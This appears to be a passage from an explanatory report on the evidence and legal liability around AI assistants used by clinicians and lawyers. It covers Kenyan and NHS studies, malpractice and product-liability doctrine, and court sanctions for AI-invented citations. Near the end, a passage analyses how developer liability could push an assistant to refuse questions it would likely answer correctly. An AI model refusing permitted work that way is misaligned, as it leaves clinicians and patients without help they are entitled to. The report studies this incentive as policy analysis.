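A trial with a firmer outcome soon followed. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and published the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They again assigned clinicians at random, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

The failure rate was 2.2% among patients seen with AI (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% among those seen without it (94 of 4,654). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The difference probably changed direction after adjustment because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. One busy clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The result is consistent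 with a modest benefit or none, and rules out a large one.

This result is consistent with the earlier fall in errors. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so there was little room to improve, and many mistakes in primary care don't change whether an infection clears up. The trial also offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% fully and another 57.3% in part.

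A 14-day count also misses some of the most important outcomes. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026), a Nairobi clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home, and he might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

Unlike the assistants that most US clinicians use, AI Consult gives feedback after the clinician has made a decision. A physician who asks a chatbot for a dose sees its answer before choosing a dose herself. The Kenyan results are therefore better evidence for making a decision before seeing an assistant's advice than for asking the assistant first.

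### Medication reviews on NHS records

British researchers have examined real patients' records in more detail, although no patient's care depended on the results. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the coded records of 277 adults in north-west England and asked it to find problems with their drugs and propose a remedy. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, had no access to guidelines or drug references. An experienced clinician then assessed its answers. npj Digital Medicine published the study in late 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint.

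It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and cleared 59 of the 71 who didn't. But it got every problem and the remedy right for only 71 of the 206, or 34%. Including the patients it rightly cleared, its output was fully correct for 46.9%. The researchers counted 178 failures:

| What went wrong | Failures | Example of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Too confident when information was missing | 51 | Withhold methotrexate, which could let a serious disease relapse, without asking a specialist |
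| Followed a guideline that didn't suit the patient | 49 | Restart four kinds of heart drug in a frail woman of 80 who had stopped them nine months earlier |
| Misunderstood how British care works | 30 | Stop one of two ramipril tablets as a duplicate, when the patient needed both to make up her dose |
| Got a fact wrong | 25 | Treat a brand of angina tablet as if it contained clopidogrel, which prevents clots |
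| Chose an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stop a contraceptive before discussing another |

Only 14% of the failures were factual, so giving the model a drug reference would have prevented few of them. Not all of the other 86% were due to bad reasoning, because the model had only coded entries, without the doctors' written notes, and couldn't ask questions. A human reviewer with the same file might not have known why the 80-year-old woman had stopped her tablets either, but would have phoned someone to ask.

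If clinicians had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% mild harm. One failure, an instruction to stop a heart-rate drug immediately, could have caused severe harm. The team deliberately included many patients with complicated prescriptions, so the error rate would be lower in an ordinary practice.

The perfect detection rate is less reliable than the list of failures, because the clinician saw the model's output while judging each case. The clinician agreed all 59 times the model cleared a patient, but when the researchers ran the same records through the model again, it flagged 37% of those patients. Although some of the later flags were surely false alarms, Normand and colleagues conclude that seeing the output probably swayed the clinician. Automation bias can affect people who evaluate an assistant as well as those who use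 it.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

All these results describe the first weeks or months of use. The best-known evidence about later effects comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced the software and some after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist. The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

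Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk attributes the fall partly to overreliance. That is plausible but unproven, because nobody assigned procedures at random. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so a heavier workload may explain the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). On those figures, fewer than half of the later procedures were done without AI, and the patients who had them may have differed from the earlier patients.

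Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from asking an assistant for a dose. At Penda, where the tool was a language model, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell, by contrast, from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and hardly changed among the rest. Those who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. But they still had the tool, so these figures don't show how they would do without it, and some may have learned mainly what to write in a note to avoid a red response. Being corrected after making a decision may also preserve skill better than being given the answer.

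If clinicians lost skill, they would miss more of an assistant's errors, which could cancel out improvements in the assistant itself. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant gives 20 wrong answers in every 1,000 and clinicians catch half, so ten get through. Some years later, the company has cut the errors to 15, but clinicians are out of practice and catch only 30%, so ten or 11 get through. A hospital that tracked only the assistant's accuracy would record an improvement even though patients were no better off.

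### Harm traced to an assistant's advice

None of these studies traced a patient's injury to an assistant's advice. During the 2025 rollout at Penda, staff filed 12 safety reports, two of which involved deaths. One of the patients who died was a young adult with chest pain. The assistant had generated several alerts, but the clinician was in the group that couldn't see them. The other was an infant with a low oxygen level. The assistant had recommended oxygen in red alerts, which the clinician may never have seen. In three other cases the assistant missed something, such as a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. Reviewers didn't count these omissions as harm caused by the assistant.

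For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda's clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians had at least partly adopted the recommendations in 67 of these. One case resulted in an inappropriate antibiotic. Follow-up found no adverse outcomes.

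Finding no injuries in studies this size is only mildly reassuring. In the randomized trial, reviewers linked none of the serious events to the tool, but with 4,693 patients in the AI group, the true rate of serious events caused by the tool could still be as high as about one in 1,600. According to its own report, the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

Errors can also enter a record before anyone asks an assistant for advice. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found these errors in notes by AI scribes, which write up consultations from speech. An assistant that later reads the wrong drug name could give sound advice about a medicine the patient doesn't take.

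### Why acceptance rates mislead

The easiest thing for a hospital to measure is how often clinicians accept the assistant's advice. In this invented example, two clinics each get 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 720 | 666 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 74 |
| Overall acceptance | 74% | 74% |

Clinicians at A are using their judgment, while those at B accept good and bad advice at the same rate. This difference doesn't show in the overall acceptance rate, and a campaign to raise that rate could lead clinicians at A to accept bad advice as often as good advice.

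In the 2024 review at Penda, clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the beneficial advice. This doesn't necessarily mean they were drawn to bad advice. When the researchers looked again at the most serious cases, most were omissions, such as the assistant endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could accept that advice by doing nothing, but they had to change a plan to accept useful advice.

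Penda's measure, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert, has a similar weakness. It helped when most alerts were right and clinicians were ignoring them. But the panel in the later trial judged about 4% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate, and a clinician trying to improve her score has a reason to follow those too. Approval buttons aren't much better, since clinicians rated only 12.5% of the tool's responses and nearly 95% of those ratings were positive.

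### What to monitor

The most important measure is the share of wrong advice that clinicians accept, and calculating it requires someone to decide which advice was wrong. Each month, a hospital can take a random sample of the assistant's answers and have a specialist write down what each patient needed before reading the answer. This avoids the bias in the NHS study and shows what the assistant left out. A second specialist should grade some of the same cases, because Penda's raters often disagreed.

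Random samples contain few errors. At the 2024 Penda rate, reviewers would have to read about 1,300 answers to find 100 harmful ones, and at a rate of 1% they would have to read 10,000. The hospital should therefore review extra answers about children and high-risk drugs, and extra answers that differ from a second model's, but leave these out of its estimate of the overall error rate.

Near-miss reports can't show how often errors happen. Penda had 12 reports, but if the sampled visits were typical, about 20,000 of the visits in that study contained a treatment error. The reports can still help find kinds of failure that nobody thought to sample, but only if the form asks whether the clinician consulted an assistant and the hospital keeps the question, the answer and the version of the model.

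The model's version matters because companies replace models often. Agweyu and colleagues recommend monitoring models continuously, as is done for new drugs. Before switching, the developer can run the new version silently beside the old one, as Penda did for its comparison group, and have specialists grade only the answers that differ in substance. This takes far less work than estimating two small error rates separately. The developer should run each question several times, since in the NHS study results were highly consistent over ten runs for only 14% of patients.

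Small practices can't do most of this. Seugling reports that in December 2026 OpenEvidence offered any US practice a free version connected to patient records. The announcement included no data on accuracy or outcomes. A practice with two doctors has no one to grade a thousand answers, so the company would have to grade them and publish the results.

Clinicians' own skill needs checking too. Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend regular practice without AI. A hospital could test clinicians on written cases without the assistant a few times a year. Hiding the assistant's alerts on a few real visits and counting what the clinician misses would measure the same thing, but it would put patients like the young adult with chest pain at risk.

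## Who is legally responsible when a clinician follows a wrong answer

Suppose an assistant recommends 5 mg of apixaban twice a day for the 82-year-old woman, her physician prescribes it, and she has a serious bleed. In the United States she would normally sue the physician for malpractice, and perhaps the hospital and the assistant's developer. There is little case law on injuries involving AI tools and no clear framework for claims against developers, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. No US court seems to have decided a malpractice case over a clinician's use of a language model, so lawyers have to reason from older rules.

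### Suing the physician

The details of malpractice law vary by state, but a patient generally has to prove that the physician owed her a duty and breached it, that the breach injured her, and that the injury did real damage. A physician takes on the duty by treating the patient. A breach means falling below the standard of care, which Physicians Practice (2026) defines as the care, skill and judgment of a reasonably competent provider in the same or a similar specialty under similar circumstances.

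The apixaban error is probably a breach. The label gives the rule, the physician knew the patient's age and weight, and looking up the dose takes a minute. The assistant's mistake is a weak excuse, because the court is judging the physician's care. A breach would be harder to prove in the case of the newborn's enoxaparin, since the label gives no dose for children and expert witnesses could reasonably disagree.

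Causation is harder to prove for apixaban. The patient must usually show that the wrong dose more likely than not caused her bleed. Suppose that three in 100 such patients bleed each year on the right dose and five in 100 on the wrong one (both rates are invented). Two of every five bleeds on the wrong dose would then be due to the error. The chance that it caused hers is 40%, so a claim based on those figures alone would fail. The chance would pass 50% only if the error more than doubled the risk. Other evidence, such as a very high level of the drug in her blood, could still win her case. But a physician who made this mistake with 100 patients could cause two extra bleeds a year and owe no damages.

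If the assistant instead correctly recommends 2.5 mg and the physician prescribes 5 mg anyway, the breach is the same as before. But consulting the assistant may have left a record that the patient's lawyer can use to show that the right dose was on the physician's screen.

Physicians who give ordinary treatment are currently usually safe from malpractice liability, even if an assistant suggested something unusual that would have worked better. The law therefore encourages clinicians to use assistants to confirm standard care and gives them little reason to depart from it. That could change if consulting an assistant becomes part of competent practice. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told Physicians Practice (2026) that AI could eventually redefine the standard of care.

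### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

Tobia and colleagues tested whether laypeople see it the same way. About 2,000 people read about a physician whose AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard drug dose. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated whether most physicians, or a reasonable physician, could have made the same decision, according to Medical Xpress (2021). The last column follows Healthcare IT News's summary of the results.

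| AI's advice | Physician's decision | Usual legal view | Mock jurors' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts it | Probably not liable | More favourable than if the physician had rejected it |
| Standard dose | Rejects it | Probably liable | Less favourable |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts it | Probably liable | No worse than rejecting it |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects it | Probably not liable | No better than accepting it |

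The result in the third row favors a physician who follows a wrong answer, but the fourth is unfavorable to one who spots it. If jurors give no credit for rejecting unusual advice, fear of a lawsuit gives physicians a reason to follow it, in addition to automation bias. Unlike the experiment, an actual trial would include expert witnesses, who could read the label aloud, and jurors would deliberate together. The experiment also didn't test how jurors would judge a physician who had no AI advice. Stremitzer, one of the researchers, calls it just one piece of a complex picture in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*.

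AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury. Jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than if the radiologist had read it only once. In an earlier experiment with the same case, jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had also missed the bleed, and information about the AI's error rate also changed their judgments.

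Writing down a diagnosis or dose before asking an assistant may therefore help a clinician in court as well as in patient care. But the evidence is about reading scans, and the second read didn't help the patient in this scenario.

### Medical boards and discrimination rules

A physician can also face discipline from the state board that issued her licence. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) advises those boards to treat AI like any other tool, with the physician "ultimately responsible" for its use and accountable for harm. Under this guidance, she should be able to explain why she followed an AI's advice, and should document her reasons if she departs from it.

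Unlike malpractice, this does not require that the patient be injured. According to the statement, a physician who follows AI without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The physician should also offer a reasonable interpretation of how an algorithm reached its output, even when nobody can trace it. That is difficult with a language model. For a drug dose, "the label halves it at her age and weight" is a better rationale than any theory about the model, and an assistant that displays the rule and the patient's facts gives the physician a rationale to put in the chart.

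The Federation of State Medical Boards also expects physicians to tell patients when and how they use AI in their care, and to get consent before entering patient data. In 2026 the federation set up a working group to draft further recommendations, especially on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. Utah is already testing AI that renews prescriptions, although the state's medical licensing board called for suspending the pilot, according to a July letter to the federation from Public Citizen (2026) and other organisations.

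Some states legally require clinicians to review AI output. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if they stay within their licence and review the records the AI creates. They must also tell patients that they use AI. Since January 2025, California has required a notice on AI-written clinical messages to patients unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. Like the FDA's exclusion for decision support, this exemption relies on the clinician's licence as a safeguard. The Minnesota Medical Association (2026) calls AI regulation a patchwork and notes that most of it applies to all sectors and doesn't mention healthcare.

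A federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids healthcare providers that receive federal funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The Cockcroft–Gault formula uses age and sex. That doesn't make it unlawful, but a clinic should know that its software relies on the formula and whether the formula works less well for some patients. A clinic can't list a general chatbot's inputs in advance because users can type anything.

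The American Medical Association objected in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* that the rule exposes physicians to penalties for relying on such tools. Jesse Ehrenfeld, its president at the time, said that "solely the clinician" was liable, Law360 reported. That overstates the rule, which also applies to hospitals.

### The hospital and the developer

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence and can also be liable for its own in choosing or maintaining equipment. It would probably bear more responsibility if it had added an assistant to every patient's record than if its physicians had downloaded an app themselves. The boards' federation says that whoever selects an AI tool for clinical decisions should train physicians to use it, give them performance reports and review it regularly. A patient's lawyer could cite a hospital's failure to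 do so.

The patient could also sue the developer for negligence or under product liability law. Product liability can make a seller pay for an injury from a defective product without proof of carelessness, although in practice claims about design and warnings are often close to negligence claims. For a product liability claim, the patient would first have to show that an assistant's answer is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. A federal appeals court ruled that the book's ideas and expression weren't a product, but distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass.

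An assistant that summarises the treatment of blood clots resembles the encyclopedia, while one that calculates a dose from a patient's weight and creatinine is more like the chart. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, argue that FDA-regulated software seems to have the status of a medical product. If so, a developer that keeps its assistant outside the device rules can also more easily argue that it sells information.

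Courts may be moving the other way. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide. A federal judge let product liability claims against a chatbot's maker proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Under that distinction, the patient would have a stronger claim that the software was defective because it never prompted for her weight than that the sentence "Give 5 mg" was false.

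In August 2026 a patient, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice. A company spokesperson answered that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and shouldn't be a substitute for medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). That reply would make little sense if the user were a physician relying on ChatGPT for Clinicians, because a doctor would already be involved. OpenAI could better argue that the physician had the training and the duty to check the answer.

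### The learned intermediary rule

Drug makers already have a version of that argument. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device must warn physicians of its risks but doesn't have to warn patients, as Winston & Strawn's *Product Liability & Mass Torts Digest* explains. The physician uses that warning and her knowledge of the patient to decide what to prescribe and what to tell the patient. If the warning was adequate, a patient who never saw it usually can't sue the maker for failing to warn.

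This rule partly fits AI assistants, because a licensed clinician stands between the software and the patient, and the developer can't examine the patient. Courts would have less reason to apply it if the software acted without the clinician. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* warns that companies could lose this defence if their AI bypasses the physician's decision.

The weak point in a developer's defence is its warning. The apixaban label lists specific dangers that the maker learned of from trials and reports. A clinician who reads "AI can make mistakes" doesn't learn that an assistant confuses a laboratory's eGFR with creatinine clearance. The developer can't list every error in advance, because the assistant writes a new answer each time, but it could warn of errors it has found in testing. A developer that knew of a recurring dosing error and didn't disclose it would have a poor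 claim to the defence. The rule also covers only failures to warn, so it wouldn't necessarily protect a company whose software was badly designed.

The assistant can also act as an intermediary between the drug maker and the physician. If she reads the assistant's summary instead of the label, and the summary leaves out the itraconazole interaction, the drug maker has given its warning but she hasn't seen it. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* suggests that drug makers may need to write warnings in formats that AI can process.

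### What terms of service can achieve

Terms of service can cap what the developer owes the clinician or hospital that accepted them, and can state that the clinician makes the final decision. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* that the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful death case because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The case didn't involve a language model, but the developer of an AI assistant would surely cite it.

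The terms can't normally take away the patient's right to sue, because she never agreed to them. But they may contain an indemnification clause, which requires the clinician or hospital to reimburse the developer for what it pays her. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's liability framework of October 2026 targets such clauses. Many malpractice policies exclude liability that a physician has taken on by contract, so the physician may have to pay the reimbursement personally.

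NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* recommends bargaining for the reverse, with the developer providing indemnification, carrying adequate insurance and agreeing that the disclaimers in its terms don't apply. A large health system may get this, but a physician who signs up for a free app at home accepts whatever terms it comes with.

### Who should be liable

The case for holding the clinician responsible is that she makes the decision. She can examine the patient, read the label and decline to prescribe. Holding her responsible also makes it clear to the patient whom to sue. If she could blame the software, she would have less reason to check it. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a healthcare lawyer, considers the boards' position consistent with the Cures Act, according to his firm, Epstein Becker Green. The Act's independent-review requirement also depends on the clinician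 checking the software.

The American Medical Association (AMA) argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patients when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In one of its examples, an AI makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify those inputs. In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended and to make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harm from tools they require. Bettelheim and Owens report that it also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data. The AMA represents the physicians who would benefit from this protection, but its argument is sound for errors that only the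 developer can see.

One way to assign responsibility for an error is to ask who could prevent it at the lowest cost. If a physician's time is worth $150 an hour, a one-minute check costs $2.50. Suppose OpenEvidence could fix a fault in its search for $1 million. Spread over the roughly 14 million questions about clinical decisions it gets each month, that is about seven cents a question in the first month alone. The company should bear the cost of that fault, because having every clinician check for it would be far more expensive. But if a physician types a patient's weight in pounds when it should be in kilograms, she can prevent the error in seconds, while the company can only make it easier to notice.

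Many errors fall between these. The physician could have caught the apixaban error by reading the label, and the developer could have caught it by testing the model on the label's dosing rule. Sharing liability gives both a reason to check, though it makes the lawsuit slower and more expensive for the patient.

### How liability would change the answers

If only the clinician is liable, a developer loses little in court when its assistant gives a wrong answer. The developer can let the assistant answer almost any question and add a disclaimer that the clinician is responsible, which is free and supports its defence. Reputation and competition would still push the developer to be accurate, but less so for rare errors, because physicians seldom notice them.

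If the developer is liable for every wrong answer, it has a reason to refuse too often. The earlier formula for when to answer compared all the benefit to the patient with all the harm. A developer receives only part of the benefit, through subscriptions or advertising, and normally isn't liable for harm that follows a refusal. Suppose it receives a tenth of the benefit, a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, and clinicians catch three fifths of errors.

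| Share of the harm the developer pays for | Accuracy at which answering pays |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 95.2% |
| All | 97.6% |

On these assumptions, answering benefits patients on balance at any accuracy above 80%. A developer that paid for all the harm would still refuse a question it had a 90% chance of answering correctly. In practice it would pay for much less, because many injured patients never learn that software was involved or can't prove causation. If one in ten recovered their losses, a developer legally liable for all the harm would set its threshold for answering at about the right level, though most injured patients would get nothing.

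If the law protected physicians from liability when they used AI "as intended", developers could narrow the intended use to exclude the very old, children and anyone with failing kidneys, while their AI kept answering questions about those patients. Physicians would lose protection for the patients they most need help with, and might not know it.

Courts or legislatures could reduce these problems by giving developers credit only for specific warnings. If a warning names a check that only the physician can do, such as looking for itraconazole on the medication list, it is fair to hold her responsible for skipping it. Developers would then have a legal reason to write specific warnings and to keep a record of exactly what their assistants told clinicians.

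## Lawyers who rely on AI for a client's case

Like clinicians, lawyers act on an AI assistant's answers on someone else's behalf. Their mistakes are easier to study than clinicians' because lawyers file their work in court, where an opponent has good reason to look up the cases it cites.

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York suit against an airline. Two lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up, and they kept defending it after the airline's lawyers said the cases didn't exist. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts now quote that line to other lawyers.

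### What the count of court decisions shows

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. In October, Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, sorted the database's 1,492 US entries and attributed 885 (59%) to people representing themselves and 587 (39%) to lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in just over nine months of 2026.

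These shares can't show whether a law licence makes a false citation less likely, because nobody knows how many briefs each group wrote with AI. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't track all fake citations. A case enters it only if someone notices the error and a judge then discusses it in a decision. Many entries are warnings, and Vaquill AI found that only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

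Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates one documented error per 41,000 cases, based on an earlier US count of errors and the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023. Clio sells software to law firms and has an interest in a low figure. The rate among AI-assisted briefs is surely higher, because most of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI and the count leaves out errors that nobody caught.

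The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Some of the decline may disappear as older decisions are found. The total grew by 150 between October 10 and November 23, more than the 117 cases dated to the fourth quarter, which suggests that he was still adding earlier ones.

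The count could also fall because the errors have become harder to spot. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 false statements of law in a quarter, all of them invented cases, and courts catch 40%. That produces 400 decisions. If half of the false statements were wrong descriptions of real cases, and courts caught only 10% of those, the count would drop to 250 with just as many errors. The catch rates are hypothetical, but the shift is plausible because a search tool that retrieves real cases removes invented cases before it removes wrong descriptions of real ones.

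### Lawyers with training and resources

Many of the entries involve people representing themselves or lawyers at small firms, as Mukunda (2026) points out in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*. But in April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for invented citations in a motion. Lawyers from an opposing firm had found them, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell had AI policies and required training, but its staff hadn't followed them, and a second review before filing also missed the errors.

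The lawyer who signed the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, is a closer parallel to a physician who has taken a course on language models. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he was running the firm's trial of an AI search tool and used the tool to draft and condense arguments. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the citations himself.

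Five days after the filing, the opposing lawyers reported that it contained invented quotations and false statements of law. A day later the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge (Will, 2026) wrote that a lawyer can't hand the duty to check to a paralegal, much less to an AI program. In November she ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. She didn't penalize the firm because it had a written policy and had trained more than 200 employees before the filing. She also saw no point in ordering him to take a class on AI ethics, since he already led the firm's training.

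Other courts were harsher. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each in June and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI when they first corrected the filing. In February, a New York judge decided to enter default judgment against a client in a trademark case after his lawyer had filed false citations three times, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026). The client therefore lost without a decision on the merits.

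### Tests of legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have promoted retrieval as a way to prevent invented cases, as the makers of clinical tools have for invented papers. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant publishers, and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it.

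The legal tools hallucinated on between 17% (Lexis+ AI) and 33% (Westlaw's assistant) of questions, and GPT-4 on 43%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the range for the legal tools. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The decision it relied on was real, so a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

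Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested its Practical Law tool, which wasn't meant for researching case law. It said its own tests of the Westlaw assistant had found about 90% accuracy. The researchers then got access to the Westlaw assistant, which did worse than the tool they had tested first. LexisNexis replied that it had promised real linked citations, not perfect answers. That fairly describes what retrieval can deliver, but a lawyer who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement could easily have expected more.

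A better objection is that the questions were deliberately hard. Some contained a false premise, such as a judge's dissent in a case where the judge hadn't dissented, so the rates don't apply to a lawyer's ordinary questions. The tools also date from 2024. Newer tests cover whole briefs. According to Hicks, research by Harvey, a legal AI company, found that even the strongest models sometimes concede points the client didn't need to give up, drop strong arguments from earlier filings or rely on decisions a court has set aside.

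Tools sold to lawyers also appear in the court decisions. Most entries involving US lawyers don't identify the tool, but Vaquill AI found 117 that do. About 57 name ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for legal work.

### A randomized trial with law students

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned upper-level law students to do six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal tool with retrieval), with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity (quality for the time spent) on five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The gains were largest for demanding work such as drafting a persuasive letter.

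Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but included some hallucinations, while those who used Vincent AI included about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. This is stronger evidence for retrieval than the Stanford test, because the study measured the work students handed in after using the tool. But the students had no client or opponent, and a brief can fail for reasons other than hallucinations.

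An assistant can save more time than it takes to check its work, though sometimes not much more. Suppose it cuts the work on a brief with 20 citations from ten hours to six. If a lawyer spends ten minutes reading each cited passage, checking takes three hours and 20 minutes, so she saves only 40 minutes overall. If she spends one minute confirming that each case exists, she saves three hours and 40 minutes. The shorter check would have caught the errors in *Mata* but not the ones in Delaware, where the cases were real.

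### The duty to verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. A lawyer who relies on a tool's output without enough independent checking may breach the duty of competence. How much is enough depends on the tool and the task. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on the use of AI. The opinion is advisory, but under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a brief in federal court already certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims have a basis in law.

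The opinion allows less checking when a tool is designed for legal work and the lawyer has good reason from experience to trust it. This is sensible in principle, since nobody can recheck everything, but it is also how automation bias develops. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. Counsel in that case had used Westlaw's CoCounsel.

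Courts disagree on whether they need new rules for AI. One state's 2026 rule requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to the UNC Law Library. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it, according to Vaquill AI. A certificate probably would do little to make lawyers check their filings if they already sign them under Rule 11 without checking.

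### Who finds the error, and who pays for it

Lawyers and clinicians differ most in what happens after they accept a wrong answer from an AI. The table separates false citations from missed arguments because courts are much better at exposing false citations.

| | False citation | Missed legal argument | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can detect it | The opponent, the judge or anyone who reads the brief | Mainly a lawyer who knows the client's case | The pharmacist, a nurse or the prescriber |
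| How soon | Within minutes of looking | Perhaps never | Before the first dose, after an injury or never |
| Whether it can be undone | Usually, with a corrected brief | Often not once the court has ruled | The dose can change, but a bleed can't be reversed |
| Who bears it | The lawyer, and sometimes the client | The client | The patient |

Software can do part of the work of checking citations. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, offers a free tool that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection. Hospital order alerts similarly check doses, but unlike the citation tool, they also need facts about the patient.

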